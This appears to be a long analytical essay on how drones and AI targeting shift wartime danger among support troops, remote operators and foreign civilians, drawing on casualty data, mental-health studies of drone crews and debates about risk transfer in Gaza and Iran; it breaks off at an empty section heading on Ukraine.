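The six who died at Port Shuaiba were aged 20 to 54 and belonged to the 103rd Sustainment Command, an Army Reserve supply unit from Iowa. Three of those on the refuelling plane served in the Ohio Air National Guard, so nine of the 13 who died in March were part-time service members. Seven of the 13 were officers, counting one warrant officer (a technical specialist ranking between sergeants and lieutenants). Officers make up less than 3% of the Russians on Mediazona's list, and their share has fallen steadily since the invasion.

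Many more people were injured than killed. The War Horse, a news site that covers the US military, obtained records of more than 400 casualties between 28 February and 8 April through a freedom-of-information request. More than 270 were in the Army, and about a third of those were reservists. The Navy had 64, the Air Force 51 and the Marines 19. At least 17 casualties were life-threatening. Each record describes an incident, so someone hurt twice appears twice. The records also include details missing from the Pentagon's disputed monthly totals, such as the 70 casualties on 18 March.

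At least 170 of the injured had head trauma, which a blast can cause even in people not hit by fragments. By 13 July the official count was 414 wounded and 14 dead, or about 30 wounded for each death, compared with about seven in Iraq and Afghanistan. The ratio is higher partly because the Iranian attacks shook whole buildings full of people, and perhaps also because doctors now recognise mild brain injuries they once missed.

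US Central Command, which runs operations in the region, said "almost all" of the wounded had returned to duty. Most people with mild brain injuries recover fully, but some don't. An Army colonel who was at a desk in Port Shuaiba during the attack still had headaches and trouble seeing in July. Voters hear little about such injuries, and nobody yet knows how many will last.

### Has the danger moved to support troops?

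Most of the Americans killed in the Iran war were support troops and aircrew, mainly because there was no ground invasion. Iran could most easily reach the Americans who supplied, refueled and directed the air war. Machines did not replace infantry who would otherwise have fought in Tehran.

Attacks on the rear are also older than drones. In February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans, many of them reservists in a water purification unit. Drones make such attacks cheaper and easier to repeat. Iran did not have to get a pilot past American fighters to strike Port Shuaiba, and it could accept losing many other drones on the way.

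In Ukraine, both sides now hunt drivers, medics and drone crews, and supply soldiers are in more danger than they were in 2022. The infantry are still in great danger. Russia's losses have been heaviest among volunteers and, for a time, prisoners, whom it sends into assaults.

### When machines replace a soldier's risk and when they add to it

Robots can save soldiers' lives even when more soldiers die than before. Suppose a hypothetical brigade makes 1,000 supply trips a month, each with a crew of two, and enemy drones raise the chance that a trip kills its crew from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50. Expected deaths rise from 2 a month to 40. If robots then take over nine trips in ten, expected deaths fall to 4, which is still twice the number before the drones.

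| Situation | Trips by soldiers | Chance that a trip kills both | Deaths per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enemy drones | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 |
| Enemy drones, no robots | 1,000 | 1 in 50 | 40 |
| Enemy drones, robots make 90% of trips | 100 | 1 in 50 | 4 |

The robots prevent 36 of the 40 deaths, so a commander would be right to want them. But the brigade still loses twice as many people as it did before the enemy had drones, so a politician who promised that automation would make the war safer would be wrong.

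Machines reduce the risk to an army's own soldiers most when they do jobs that would otherwise put people within the enemy's reach, and when the enemy cannot send similar machines back. Drones and missiles let the United States destroy targets in Iran with few of its people at risk there, but Iranian drones and missiles still reached American bases in Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Jordan. Replacing more crewed jets with drones would also reduce the number of refuelling flights, one of which killed as many Americans in March as the attack on Port Shuaiba.

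The risk to soldiers grows when both sides can watch and strike the same ground but still need people to hold it. Jamming, bad weather or a shortage of robots then sends soldiers back to jobs that drones have made more dangerous. Autonomous weapons would overcome some jamming, but this would help attackers on both sides, and armies would still need soldiers in the trenches.

The number of people killed also depends heavily on whether a government withdraws soldiers as machines arrive or keeps them in place and uses the machines to attack more often. Russia has both drones and a supply of men who will fight for a bonus, and it has continued to accept losses of both. Machines can also let a smaller army hold out longer. If robots cut a country's monthly deaths by half but the war lasts three times as long, its total deaths will rise by half.

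## The costs borne by remote operators

Machines that keep soldiers away from the enemy still need people to run them, and some of those people are much safer than others. An American who flies a Reaper from a base in Nevada works thousands of miles from anyone who could shoot back. A Ukrainian who flies a small attack drone may sit in a cellar ten kilometres from Russian troops whose job is to find and kill drone pilots. Researchers have studied mostly Americans, so they know far more about the psychological costs of the work than about the danger.

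### From watching to going home

A Reaper crew usually has three people. The pilot flies the aircraft, the sensor operator aims its camera and the laser that guides its missiles, and the mission intelligence coordinator passes information between the crew and the units they support. Crews spend most of their time watching. In Army Times' *DOD ordered to study mental health impacts among military drone pilots* (2026), the psychiatry professor Seth Norrholm describes crews who follow one person for weeks, months or sometimes years, and see that person play football and eat with others.

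If commanders decide to attack, the crew checks that they have the intended target on screen and looks for anyone else nearby. Then the pilot fires, and the crew keeps the camera on the site. According to *The War You Never Leave* (2025), they see survivors bleeding and watch people gather bodies into blankets. Duque's *Mental Health Implications of the Remotely Piloted Aircraft (RPA) Career Field* points out that a crew can go from watching to killing to assessing the damage within minutes, and drive home to their families a few hours later. Troops returning from a deployment can benefit from time to adjust before they go home, but drone crews seldom get it.

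Drone crews near the front work faster. Small attack drones fly for minutes, so a pilot may see the target only briefly. The pilot often steers the drone into the target with the camera still running. The crew doesn't go home afterwards but eats and sleeps in a dugout or cellar, sometimes for days, because moving around could give away its position.

### How many operators become ill

In 2013 the Pentagon researchers Jean Otto and Bryant Webber published the first comparison of drone pilots with pilots of crewed aircraft, using Air Force medical records from October 2003 to December 2011. Time's *Drone Pilots* reports that drone pilots received 25.0 new diagnoses or referrals for counselling per 1,000 person-years, against 15.9 for the other pilots. After adjusting for age, deployments, time in service and earlier mental-health problems, Otto and Webber found no statistically significant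 difference and concluded that the two groups had a similar risk.

Their data show little about post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in particular. *Eye in the sky*, an Australian review (Wallace and Costello, 2017), notes that the records contained only three cases among drone pilots. The rate was 0.9 per 1,000, but the margin of error was 0.3 to 2.7, so the true rate could have been nearly four times the 0.7 found among other pilots.

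The Air Force also surveyed its operators anonymously. *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms* (Chappelle, Goodman et al., 2014) used a 17-question checklist on which people rate how much each symptom has bothered them in the past month. *Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* (Chappelle, McDonald et al., 2014) used the same checklist, apparently in the same 2012 survey, and compared the answers with those from 2010. *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators* (Nelson, Wilson and Kurina, 2022) used the medical records of 678,548 enlisted soldiers. A later Air Force survey, summarised in the Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2019), covered only operators who had witnessed at least one traumatic event through their screens.

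| Data | Drone operators | Measure | Rate among operators | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force records, 2003–2011 | Pilots | Any diagnosis or counselling | 8.2% | 6.0% of pilots of crewed aircraft |
| Air Force survey, 2010 | 670 pilots and crew | High total score for PTSD symptoms | 5% | 2% of non-combat airmen |
| Air Force survey, 2012 | 1,094 pilots and crew | High total score for PTSD symptoms | 1.6% | 12–17% of soldiers back from Iraq or Afghanistan |
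| Air Force survey, 2012 | 1,084 pilots and crew | Pattern of symptoms that fits PTSD | 4.3% | 10–18% of troops back from deployment |
| Army records, 2012–2014 | 2,856 enlisted soldiers | PTSD diagnosis | 3.3% | 6.9% of other enlisted soldiers |
| Air Force survey, published 2019 | 715 exposed to trauma | Pattern of symptoms that fits PTSD | 6.2% | None |

The two results from 2012 differ because the researchers scored the answers differently. One method counted anyone with the right combination of symptoms and found 47 probable cases, while the other required a high total score and found about 17. By either method, American drone operators have PTSD symptoms less often than soldiers who return from ground combat, but one operator in nine reported a high level of general distress in 2012.

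Medical records from October 2003 to June 2019 cover 2,687 drone pilots and 6,793 of the sensor operators and intelligence coordinators who work with them. After adjustment for age, sex, race and deployments, drone pilots had mental-health or behavioural problems on record 56% less often than other airmen, and pilots of crewed aircraft had them 69% less often. The ratio of these rates suggests that drone pilots had recorded problems about 1.4 times as often as pilots of crewed aircraft. However, the data include only crewed-aircraft pilots who had deployed, and healthy people tend to be the ones deployed.

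The enlisted crew did worse than the pilots. Their overall diagnosis rate was about the same as other airmen's, but they were diagnosed with PTSD 32% more often. Since crew and pilots watch the same screens, the difference between the two groups probably comes from who is selected as a pilot and who is willing to see a doctor.

### Killing and shift work

Keeping three seats staffed around the clock to watch one place takes 504 hours of work a week. Thirteen people could cover that by working just under 40 hours each, but ten would have to work about 50 hours each, not counting training or paperwork. In the 2012 survey, 39% of operators worked more than 50 hours a week, about half worked middle or night shifts, and more than a third changed shifts every 30 days.

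When Chappelle's teams asked operators what caused them stress, the most common answers were too few staff, extra duties, rotating shifts and long hours. Comparisons of armed and unarmed crews support these answers. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a survey from 2009 to 2011 of more than 800 people who flew the armed Predator and Reaper or the unarmed Global Hawk, which only takes pictures. High stress was about as common among Global Hawk pilots (44%) as among Predator and Reaper pilots (46%), and more common among Global Hawk sensor operators (48% against 41%). Wallace and Costello report another Air Force study in which unarmed crews were more exhausted and more cynical than armed ones. Unarmed crews don't fire weapons, so killing cannot explain their exhaustion, though they may see deaths on screen.

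Exhaustion is a different harm from trauma, however. In the 2012 survey, people who worked more than 50 hours a week or had spent more than two years on station were more likely to have symptoms that fit PTSD, but these factors together explained only about 3% of the variation. The survey did not test whether the number of strikes or deaths a person had seen made a difference. In the later Air Force survey, operators who had seen more events in which bystanders died were more likely to have PTSD symptoms, as were those who felt they shared responsibility for a bystander's death. Long hours still mattered. This survey was taken at one point in time, and people who already have symptoms may blame themselves more, but it is the best available evidence that killing bystanders harms operators in a way that a better schedule would not prevent.

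Psychologists call this harm moral injury, meaning lasting guilt, shame or a sense of betrayal after someone does, witnesses or fails to prevent something that violates their deepest moral beliefs. In 2017, Wallace and Costello searched for studies of it among drone operators and found none. Research since then relies heavily on interviews and reviews. In a 2026 review, *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, the Chinese military doctors Xue, Sun and colleagues report that crews who carry out strikes feel more guilt and shame than crews who only watch. They give no rates, and they misstate the result of the US Army study as 8.2%, so the claim needs better support.

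Moral injury also depends on whether the operator thinks the killing was justified. The New York Times' *Troops Involved in Boat Strikes Face a 'Moral Injury' Risk, Experts Say* (2025) reports that killing, even through a video screen, can have a greater psychological effect when the person believes it was wrong. The troops were attacking boats that the US government said were carrying drugs, and the legality of the attacks was disputed. Two operators who see the same images may therefore suffer very different harm if they disagree about the war.

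### What operators have reason not to report

A military pilot who receives a mental-health diagnosis loses permission to fly until treatment succeeds and the service grants a waiver, which can take three months to a year. That gives pilots a strong reason to avoid the doctor or to mention only bad sleep. Sleep disorders were the only kind of problem recorded more often in drone pilots than in other airmen, by 32%. Shift work alone could cause this, but pilots may also find it safer to report insomnia than nightmares.

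Wallace and Costello cite research in which military personnel were two to four times as likely to report symptoms in an anonymous survey as in a screening that identified them. Fewer than 1% of Air Force drone operators had a PTSD diagnosis in their records, while 4.3% reported matching symptoms anonymously. Diagnoses and questionnaires measure different things, so underreporting may not explain the whole gap. The Army result has a similar weakness, because drone operators were 35% less likely than other soldiers to be screened for PTSD. Nelson and colleagues adjusted for this difference, but no adjustment can account for people who never ask for help.

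Anonymous surveys are also incomplete, and only 49% of operators answered in 2012. If none of the others had PTSD symptoms, the true rate was about 2%. If the others had symptoms twice as often as those who answered, it was about 6.5%. The share of operators with high distress fell from 20% in 2010 to 11% in 2012, but some of that drop may reflect a change in method. Researchers visited units with paper forms in 2010, whereas operators filled in the 2012 survey on computers at work.

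Other troops' contempt is another reason for operators to keep quiet about mental-health problems. When the Pentagon created a medal for drone operators and other remote fighters in 2013, troops called it the "Nintendo Medal", and the Pentagon soon withdrew it. *A PlayStation Mentality to Killing* (2024) draws on interviews with 11 scholars, military personnel and a therapist in the United States, the Netherlands and Israel. The interviewees thought that distance from the battlefield made others more likely to look down on operators with mental-health problems, though this varied by country and unit. Better figures may come from a report that Congress has ordered the Pentagon to deliver by the end of December 2026. It must cover PTSD, burnout and moral injury among drone pilots and the analysts who study their footage, and compare them with conventional aircrew.

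### One person with many machines

Armies want one person to supervise several machines, partly because crews are scarce. Researchers who study how people control robots estimate the limit with a simple formula, which they call fan-out:

machines per person = 1 + (time a machine can work alone ÷ time a person needs to deal with it)

If a drone can fly alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention, one person can handle ten drones, but without any rest. If a drone finds a possible target and the supervisor needs 5 minutes to judge who is on the screen, the limit falls below three. One person can therefore manage the fewest drones during the decisions that matter most, and a supervisor with ten must either leave some waiting or decide faster.

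AI targeting tools create a similar problem for people who don't fly drones. A person who approves or rejects 120 proposed targets in a ten-hour shift has five minutes for each, including the time to open the file. By comparison, a Reaper crew may have watched one man for a month.

Studies of current crews suggest that automation could affect supervisors' mental health in two opposite ways. Norrholm thinks that long watching creates intimacy with the target, so a person who sees each target for five minutes might grieve less. But the number of events in which bystanders died predicted PTSD symptoms, and someone who approves many strikes a day may be responsible for far more deaths than a crew that carries out one a month. Automation could therefore reduce the number of operators harmed while increasing the harm to each one who remains. Supervisors may also learn less about what happened,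 which could spare them guilt or leave them with doubts they cannot settle. The available surveys cover people who work on one aircraft at a time, so it is unclear from them which effect is stronger.

### Crews near the front

Pilots of small attack drones have to work close to the front because their radio links or optical fibres have limited range. The enemy can trace the radio signals, follow a drone back to its landing place, or watch for people carrying batteries and antennas. *Rubicon Reveals Limits of Russia's Drone Centralization* (2026), from the Jamestown Foundation, puts the zone where drones make movement deadly at up to 25 kilometres from the line of contact, so most of these crews live inside it.

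Both armies have good reason to look for drone crews. Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces make up 2.5% of its troops and supposedly account for 35% of hits on enemy targets, according to Radio Svoboda's *Сили безпілотних систем*. That would be about 21 times as many hits per person as in the rest of the army. Other Ukrainian units fly drones too, and armies tend to exaggerate the results of their newest branch, but even a much smaller ratio would make a drone crew a more valuable target than the same number of infantry.

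Rubicon, a specialised Russian drone organisation, hunts Ukrainian drone pilots, as Zoria (2026) reports in *Russia's Rubicon hunts Ukrainian drone pilots*. Kulish (2026), in *What's it like to fight against Rubicon, elite Russian drone unit*, traces it to an order by the defence minister, Andrei Belousov, in August 2024. Some of its units fly attack drones near the front, some do reconnaissance and others strike deep behind Ukrainian lines. During the fighting in Russia's Kursk region, its fibre-optic drones, which jamming cannot stop, cut Ukraine's main supply route.

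Ukraine targets Rubicon in return. The Ukrainian general Andrii Biletskyi told reporters that his corps had used unlimited drones against every Rubicon position it found, and that Rubicon's morale had fallen sharply. In November 2026 Ukraine said it had hit four Russian drone control posts in one day, including one of Rubicon's (Vivdych 2026, *Ukraine says it struck four Russian drone control posts in a day*). That month Ukrainian drones also hit a base for Rubicon operators in the occupied city of Berdiansk, 107 kilometres from the front (Burdeinaya 2026, *Охота на охотников*).

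These are mostly Ukrainian claims, and neither army publishes its drone crew losses. Crews probably die less often than assault infantry, since they stay hidden and don't cross open ground, but no public figures show the difference. Like American crews, they see the people they kill on a screen, so they may face both the psychological harm of remote killing and the danger of ordinary combat. Xue and colleagues cite a 21.5% rate of complex PTSD, a severe form of the disorder, among Ukrainian troops exposed to combat. The rate among drone crews specifically could be higher or lower.

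### Who becomes an operator

In the 2012 Air Force survey, 88% of operators were men, 54% were 30 or younger, and three quarters had no combat experience before joining a drone unit. Slightly under half were officers, who flew the aircraft and would normally have a university degree, and the rest were enlisted. In the longer run of Air Force records, 83% of drone pilots were non-Hispanic white, compared with 70% of the enlisted crew and 67% of other airmen.

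Nelson and colleagues found that the Army's drone operators, who are enlisted, were about two years younger than other enlisted soldiers, more often male, white and single, and more likely to have high scores on the military's entrance test. Their sex and race do not set them apart much from the infantry, since white men are also more likely to choose combat jobs, but their test scores might. People with high scores come more often from better schools and better-off families, so the move from rifles to drones probably shifts some of the work of killing towards the middle of the income scale, as the broader rise in the skills of American recruits would suggest. Researchers have not published operators' home towns or family incomes, so nobody can yet calculate a casualty gap for psychological injury. Any such calculation should count the enlisted crew separately from the pilots, because the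 crew have more PTSD diagnoses and less rank to protect them.

Civilian contractors also do some of this work. Private companies supply analysts who study drone footage for the US military, and in 2015 the Air Force began hiring firms to fly unarmed surveillance missions. The Air Force and Army studies cover only service members.

Outside the United States the evidence is thin. *The contribution of personal and seniority variables*, a study of 41 Israeli operators at one base, found that their average age was 26 and that most were men and unmarried. Over 70% had served longer than the 36 months of compulsory service. In Ukraine and Russia, a man who expects to be sent to an assault unit has reason to prefer a drone crew, and technical training probably helps him get in. If so, the safer job goes more often to people with more schooling, leaving fewer of them in the infantry.

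### Whether full autonomy would spare operators

An autonomous weapon needs no pilot on a night shift and no sensor operator who has to watch a child walk into the picture. Near the front, it would also emit no control signal for the enemy to trace. The harm to operators is therefore a reason to want such weapons, and it is strongest for crews in Ukraine and Russia, who risk death as well as psychological harm. Fewer people would have to watch the killing, but someone would still decide where to release the weapon, and technicians near the front would still have to launch it.

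The opposing argument is that operators are often the last people on the attacking side who see what an attack does. *Drones, Risk, and Moral Injury* treats operators as moral agents, who can judge a killing wrong even when others consider it permissible under traditional just war principles. An operator who sees a family arrive can hold fire or object, and can talk about the strike afterwards. Daniel Hale, a former US Air Force intelligence analyst, received a 45-month prison sentence in 2021 for leaking documents about American drone strikes. Nobody could have been troubled enough by the strikes to take that risk if they had gone unwatched.

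Recordings of autonomous attacks would come too late to stop them, and would be useful only if someone watched. Defenders of autonomy can argue that cameras would still record every attack and that investigators could watch the footage without having pulled a trigger. But armies keep most strike footage secret, and an official who would rather not know about dead bystanders can choose not to watch it, whereas a Reaper crew has to watch.

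They can also object that it is unfair to keep people in a harmful job to act as everyone else's conscience. Using a draft to prevent wars raises a similar objection. But much of the harm to American operators comes from long hours, rotating shifts and too few colleagues, and an air force could reduce it by hiring more people and letting pilots see a psychologist without losing their flying status. Neither change would remove the guilt of killing a bystander. Some of that guilt is an accurate response to what happened, and a military could also reduce it by killing fewer bystanders.

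## Whether the danger moves to foreign civilians

Long before software could propose targets, scholars were asking what happens to bystanders when armies protect their own soldiers. The sociologist Martin Shaw gave the best-known answer, which he called risk transfer, after the American-led wars of the 1990s and early 2000s. In *Risk-Transfer Militarism and the Legitimacy of War After Iraq* (2004), Shaw argued that since Vietnam the main political danger of a war had been televised deaths, so Western governments learned to fight with very few losses of their own. They bombed from high altitude or long range, left as much ground fighting as they could to local allies, and accepted that some bombs would hit civilians. Shaw called these incidents "small massacres". Nobody intended any particular one, but planners expected some. Most killed a handful of people, though the bombing of the Amiriya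 shelter in Baghdad in 1991 killed around 400.

| War | Western combat deaths | Enemy military deaths | Civilians killed directly by Western forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf, 1991 | 250 | 20,000–56,000 | 3,500 |
| Kosovo, 1999 | 0 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Afghanistan, 2001–03 | 60 | Thousands, perhaps tens of thousands | 1,000–10,000 |
| Iraq, 2003 | 140 | 9,200 | 3,750–9,900 |

Shaw offers these estimates only as orders of magnitude. In all four wars, Western forces killed at least ten civilians for every soldier they lost. But they probably killed more enemy soldiers than civilians, and far fewer civilians than Allied bombers did in the Second World War. Whether danger moved to civilians therefore depends on the comparison. Civilians were safer than under earlier bombing, but often less safe than if Western troops had taken more risks. The philosopher Jeff McMahan argues that by bombing Kosovo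 from high altitude, NATO killed more civilians than it would have by flying lower and sending ground troops. The dead included ethnic Albanians, whom NATO had gone to war to protect.

Many more civilians can die after the bombing. Shaw's table lists between 60,000 and 111,000 deaths from ruined water, power and health services in Iraq after the 1991 war. In a later essay for E-International Relations, *The Legitimacy of War Today*, Shaw argued that Western governments avoided much of the blame for such deaths because their responsibility was less direct.

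### Levy's figures for Gaza

The Israeli political scientist Yagil Levy agrees that armies transfer risk but objects that Shaw's account leaves little room for change. In *Whose Life Is Worth More?*, he argues that a state ranks the value of its soldiers' lives, its own civilians' lives and enemy civilians' lives in a "death hierarchy" that can shift within a single campaign. If the public won't accept soldiers' deaths but will accept heavy force, enemy civilians bear the danger. If it will accept neither, the government may hold back and leave its own civilians less protected.

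Levy also warns that deaths in different wars are hard to compare because the goals and terrain differ. In an article for Good Authority, Levy therefore compared two Israeli ground operations in Gaza, Cast Lead (2008–09) and Protective Edge (2014). The figures for Gazan deaths come from the Israeli military and are lower than the United Nations'. The Israeli deaths include only soldiers killed in the ground fighting.

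| | Cast Lead | Protective Edge |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli soldiers killed | 9 | 44 |
| Gazan civilians killed | 295 | 761 |
| Gazan combatants killed | 709 | 936 |
| Civilians killed per Israeli soldier | 33 | 17 |
| Civilians killed per Gazan combatant | 0.4 | 0.8 |

In *Has the "Spider Web" Theory Really Collapsed?*, Levy (2015) concludes that the Israeli army would have lost even more soldiers in 2014 if it had not put Gazan civilians in greater danger. Civilian deaths per combatant doubled. Judged by civilian deaths per Israeli soldier, Israel seems to have transferred less risk that year, but Levy thinks this is misleading because the mission had changed. The army had to destroy tunnels beneath crowded districts, which meant fighting at close quarters, and Levy found that Israelis were more willing to accept military deaths than in earlier operations.

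The numbers alone cannot prove this, since fighting deeper inside a city would raise civilian deaths even if soldiers took every reasonable risk. Evidence about tactics strengthens Levy's case. The army used explosive weapons with wide effects in dense areas, and a soldier told the Israeli group Breaking the Silence that troops could shoot anyone they saw nearby in districts whose residents had been warned to leave. A UN commission found that concern for soldiers' safety had influenced the army's conduct, "at times overriding any concern for minimizing civilian casualties". Israel denies transferring risk and says that it respects the rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain.

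### Whose lives an army should risk

Levy describes how states rank lives but doesn't argue for how they should. The Israeli philosopher Asa Kasher and the Israeli general Amos Yadlin took up that moral question in a 2005 paper on fighting terrorism. After Operation Cast Lead, the philosophers Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer attacked their position, and The New York Review of Books published an exchange between the two sides.

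Kasher and Yadlin deny that they put their soldiers' safety above that of enemy civilians in general. They argue that a state's duties depend on who controls the territory, because it must protect its citizens and everyone else under its effective control. A soldier is also a citizen, in Israel often a conscript, so the state needs a good reason to put that soldier in danger. In territory it does not control, the army must make serious efforts to get civilians out of the way, and they cite the leaflets, warning fire and more than 150,000 phone calls Israel used during Operation Cast Lead. After those efforts, they see no justification for endangering soldiers further to protect the people who remain.

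Margalit and Walzer reply that an attacking army never controls the ground it is attacking. They imagine that Hezbollah has seized Manara, an Israeli kibbutz. Israeli soldiers retaking it would surely accept some danger to spare the residents, so they owe the same care to civilians elsewhere. A state may do more to rescue its own citizens, but nationality is irrelevant when its soldiers create the danger. Warnings are not enough either. Some people stay because they are old or sick, are caring for someone who is, fear looters, or have nowhere to go. An army has to find out who is still there, which usually puts soldiers at risk. Kasher and Yadlin answer that such demands encourage militants to hide among civilians.

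Both sides accept Walzer's principle that soldiers must try to reduce civilian deaths and accept some burden to do it. They disagree about whether that burden must include danger to the soldiers. Automated fighting could make that disagreement less important. If a drone or a robot can check whether a house is empty, the army loses only time and perhaps a machine, and Kasher and Yadlin would no longer have their reason for not requiring the check. In Kosovo, pilots flew high to stay alive, but a drone could have flown low without endangering a crew.

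The American philosopher Bradley Strawser goes further and argues that armies have a duty to use drones when doing so achieves a justified aim without exposing soldiers to deadly danger, provided the safer method is no less just. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014) quotes Strawser's view that drones continue a long history of moving fighters further from their enemies. If archery and artillery are acceptable, distance alone can't make drones wrong. But the argument covers only a drone that replaces a crewed aircraft in an attack that is already justified, and that harms civilians no more than the aircraft would. It does not justify attacks that an army makes only because drones have made them easier.

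The legal scholar Paul Kahn doubts that killing without risk still counts as war. On the usual account, soldiers may kill enemy soldiers who have done nothing wrong, because each side threatens the other. Kahn (2002) argues in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* that when one side faces no danger, war has to become policing, with stricter rules on the use of force and different institutions to control it. Police, for example, may not bomb a block of flats to kill a suspect. One objection is that soldiers have always tried to kill without being killed, and nobody thinks an ambush must give the enemy a fair chance. In the foreword to *Killing by Remote Control*, McMahan argues that the wrong lies in reducing soldiers' risk by shifting it to civilians, except those who have made themselves liable to harm, for example by collaborating in the enemy's crimes.

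*Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) argues that an autonomous weapon could be acceptable if it distributed danger fairly, and that some such weapons would meet this condition. Whether today's weapons meet it depends on how they affect people near their targets.

### Attacks multiplied by deaths per attack

The number of civilians an air campaign kills directly is the product of two factors:

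civilian deaths = number of attacks × civilian deaths per attack

Automation can reduce the number of civilians killed per attack while increasing the number of attacks. Suppose a campaign of 1,000 attacks kills one civilian for every five attacks, or 200 in total. If better sensors and guidance halve the deaths per attack, but software makes targets so easy to find that the army attacks three times as often, the total rises to 300.

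| Situation | Attacks | Civilian deaths per attack | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 0.2 | 200 |
| More precise attacks | 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 |
| More precise attacks, three times as many | 3,000 | 0.1 | 300 |

When precision halves deaths per attack, total deaths fall only if the number of attacks less than doubles. If the number of attacks triples, deaths rise by half. A military spokesman could then accurately describe the new campaign as more precise, even though a human-rights group would also be right to call it deadlier.

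Attacking more targets would also raise the number of deaths per attack. An army usually attacks the most important targets first, so a longer list adds less important ones, such as junior fighters at home with their families. If the same staff handle three times as many targets, they also have a third of the time for each. But rapid attacks could end a war sooner and save lives on both sides.

So far the Iran war doesn't support that hope. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, told O'Connor for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that militaries use these systems mainly to produce as many targets as possible, and that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

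### The number of attacks in Gaza and Iran

The pace of the bombing is the best-documented fact, because armies announce it. O'Connor reports more than 1,000 targets hit in Iran in the first 24 hours and 13,000 after a month. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, compared official figures in *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) and found that the first days of bombing in Iran far outpaced any recent American or Israeli campaign. The Associated Press (2026), reporting the same analysis, put the daily number of targets at nearly double Israel's average for the first four days in Gaza in 2023. Within days, the campaign had hit more targets than the American-led coalition against the Islamic State group hit in its first six months.

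But two air forces were bombing Iran and only one was bombing Gaza, so the doubling may reflect the number of aircraft more than any change in how fast each air force found targets. Israel also claimed 1,600 targets on the first day of its 2024 campaign in Lebanon, after which the rate dropped. A first-day count may be high because planners had spent a long time preparing their list.

It is less certain how much of this pace came from AI. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. Hudson's *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the Pentagon made Maven a permanent programme in March, and says that it supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran. "Supported" could mean anything from choosing a target to displaying it on a map. Chatham House's *The Iran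 war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) said in March that the extent of Maven's use was unclear.

The most serious claims about Gaza come from journalists with anonymous military sources. According to a passage quoted by a reader in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), an Israeli system called Lavender reportedly identified more than 37,000 targets early in the war, and officers approved its proposals in as little as 20 seconds. Common Dreams, an American news site, relays reports that the army loosened and then lifted its limits on civilian deaths, and that commanders sometimes approved strikes they knew could kill more than 100 civilians. It also describes an AI-assisted strike on the Jabalia refugee camp in October 2023 that targeted one Hamas commander and killed at least 126 people, including 68 children.

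Israel's army accepts that it uses such systems but disputes their importance, calling them "merely tools" in a statement quoted by Chatham House. Both accounts can be true if an officer approves every target but takes only seconds to do so.

### How many civilians each attack kills

Israel's weapons and intelligence improved from one air operation in Gaza to the next before 2023, but civilians still made up about 40% of the people it killed in 2012, 2021 and 2022. Levy (2023) reports this share in *The Israeli army has dropped restraint in Gaza*, using figures from a research centre associated with Israeli intelligence. Levy attributes the lack of progress to the choice of targets. As its weapons became more accurate, the air force began to attack sites in crowded districts that it would once have ruled out, such as residential towers.

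In the May 2023 operation the civilian share of deaths fell to about a third, which the chief of staff credited to careful planning and better intelligence. Precision can evidently reduce harm when commanders use it for that purpose. Five months later, after Hamas's 7 October attack, commanders had other priorities. Levy counted 6,747 identified dead in Gaza between 7 and 26 October, before the ground invasion. At least 4,594 of them, or 68%, were women, children or men aged 60 and over.

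Levy lowers this to 61% in case Palestinian rockets that fell short caused a tenth of the civilian deaths. But that calculation subtracts those deaths from the civilian count and not from the total, and subtracting them from both gives about 66%. A larger problem is that analysts classified the dead one by one for the earlier figures, while the 2023 figure comes from Gaza's Hamas-run health ministry and uses age and sex instead. Levy expects the errors from counting teenage fighters as civilians and uninvolved men as fighters to roughly cancel out. That assumption would have to be far off to bring the civilian share down to 40%. Levy lists faster production of targets with AI as one cause, along with looser rules and attacks on private homes, and nobody outside the Israeli army can separate their effects.

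Some scholars think such comparisons mislead. Orbach, Boxman and colleagues (2026), in *Gaza and the Logic of High-Intensity Urban Warfare*, object that critics compare Gaza with campaigns in Iraq and Afghanistan where troops tried to win over the population, rather than with other intense battles for cities. The Lieber Institute's *What Aggregate Civilian-Combatant Ratios Tell Us, And What They Don't* warns that estimates of the civilian share rest on a chain of inferences and cannot show that a campaign's harm was disproportionate. The law judges proportionality attack by attack, but the total matters to the question of who bears the danger even if every attack was lawful.

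In Iran the average attack seems to have killed far fewer people than in Gaza, probably because many targets were military sites away from homes. Dividing the Congressional Research Service's figure of 1,701 civilians killed by 7 April by O'Connor's 13,000 targets gives about one recorded civilian death for every eight targets. The true rate could be higher, since many deaths may have gone unrecorded, or lower if the target count omits some of Israel's strikes.

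Some days were much worse than the average. *Civilian Harm in Iran after One Month of War* (2026), a brief by the Iranian human-rights group HRA with Airwars and the Center for Civilians in Conflict, records at least 252 civilians killed in almost 400 strikes on 9 March, about five deaths for every eight strikes. The day's civilian death toll was almost as high as Airwars's count for the whole 52-day American campaign in Yemen in 2025. HRA verified damage to 60 hospitals or medical centres, 44 schools and 129 residential buildings.

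The brief's explanations include outdated or faulty intelligence, mistaken identification and inadequate warnings. A deadly strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, drew the most attention. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian drone developer who saw in the strike a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare, but an outsider's opinion doesn't establish that software chose the school. Targeting software cannot correct an old file that labels a school as a barracks, and if it processes files faster, it may bring the mistake to an officer sooner and leave less time to notice it.

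### Civilians and short-range drones in Ukraine

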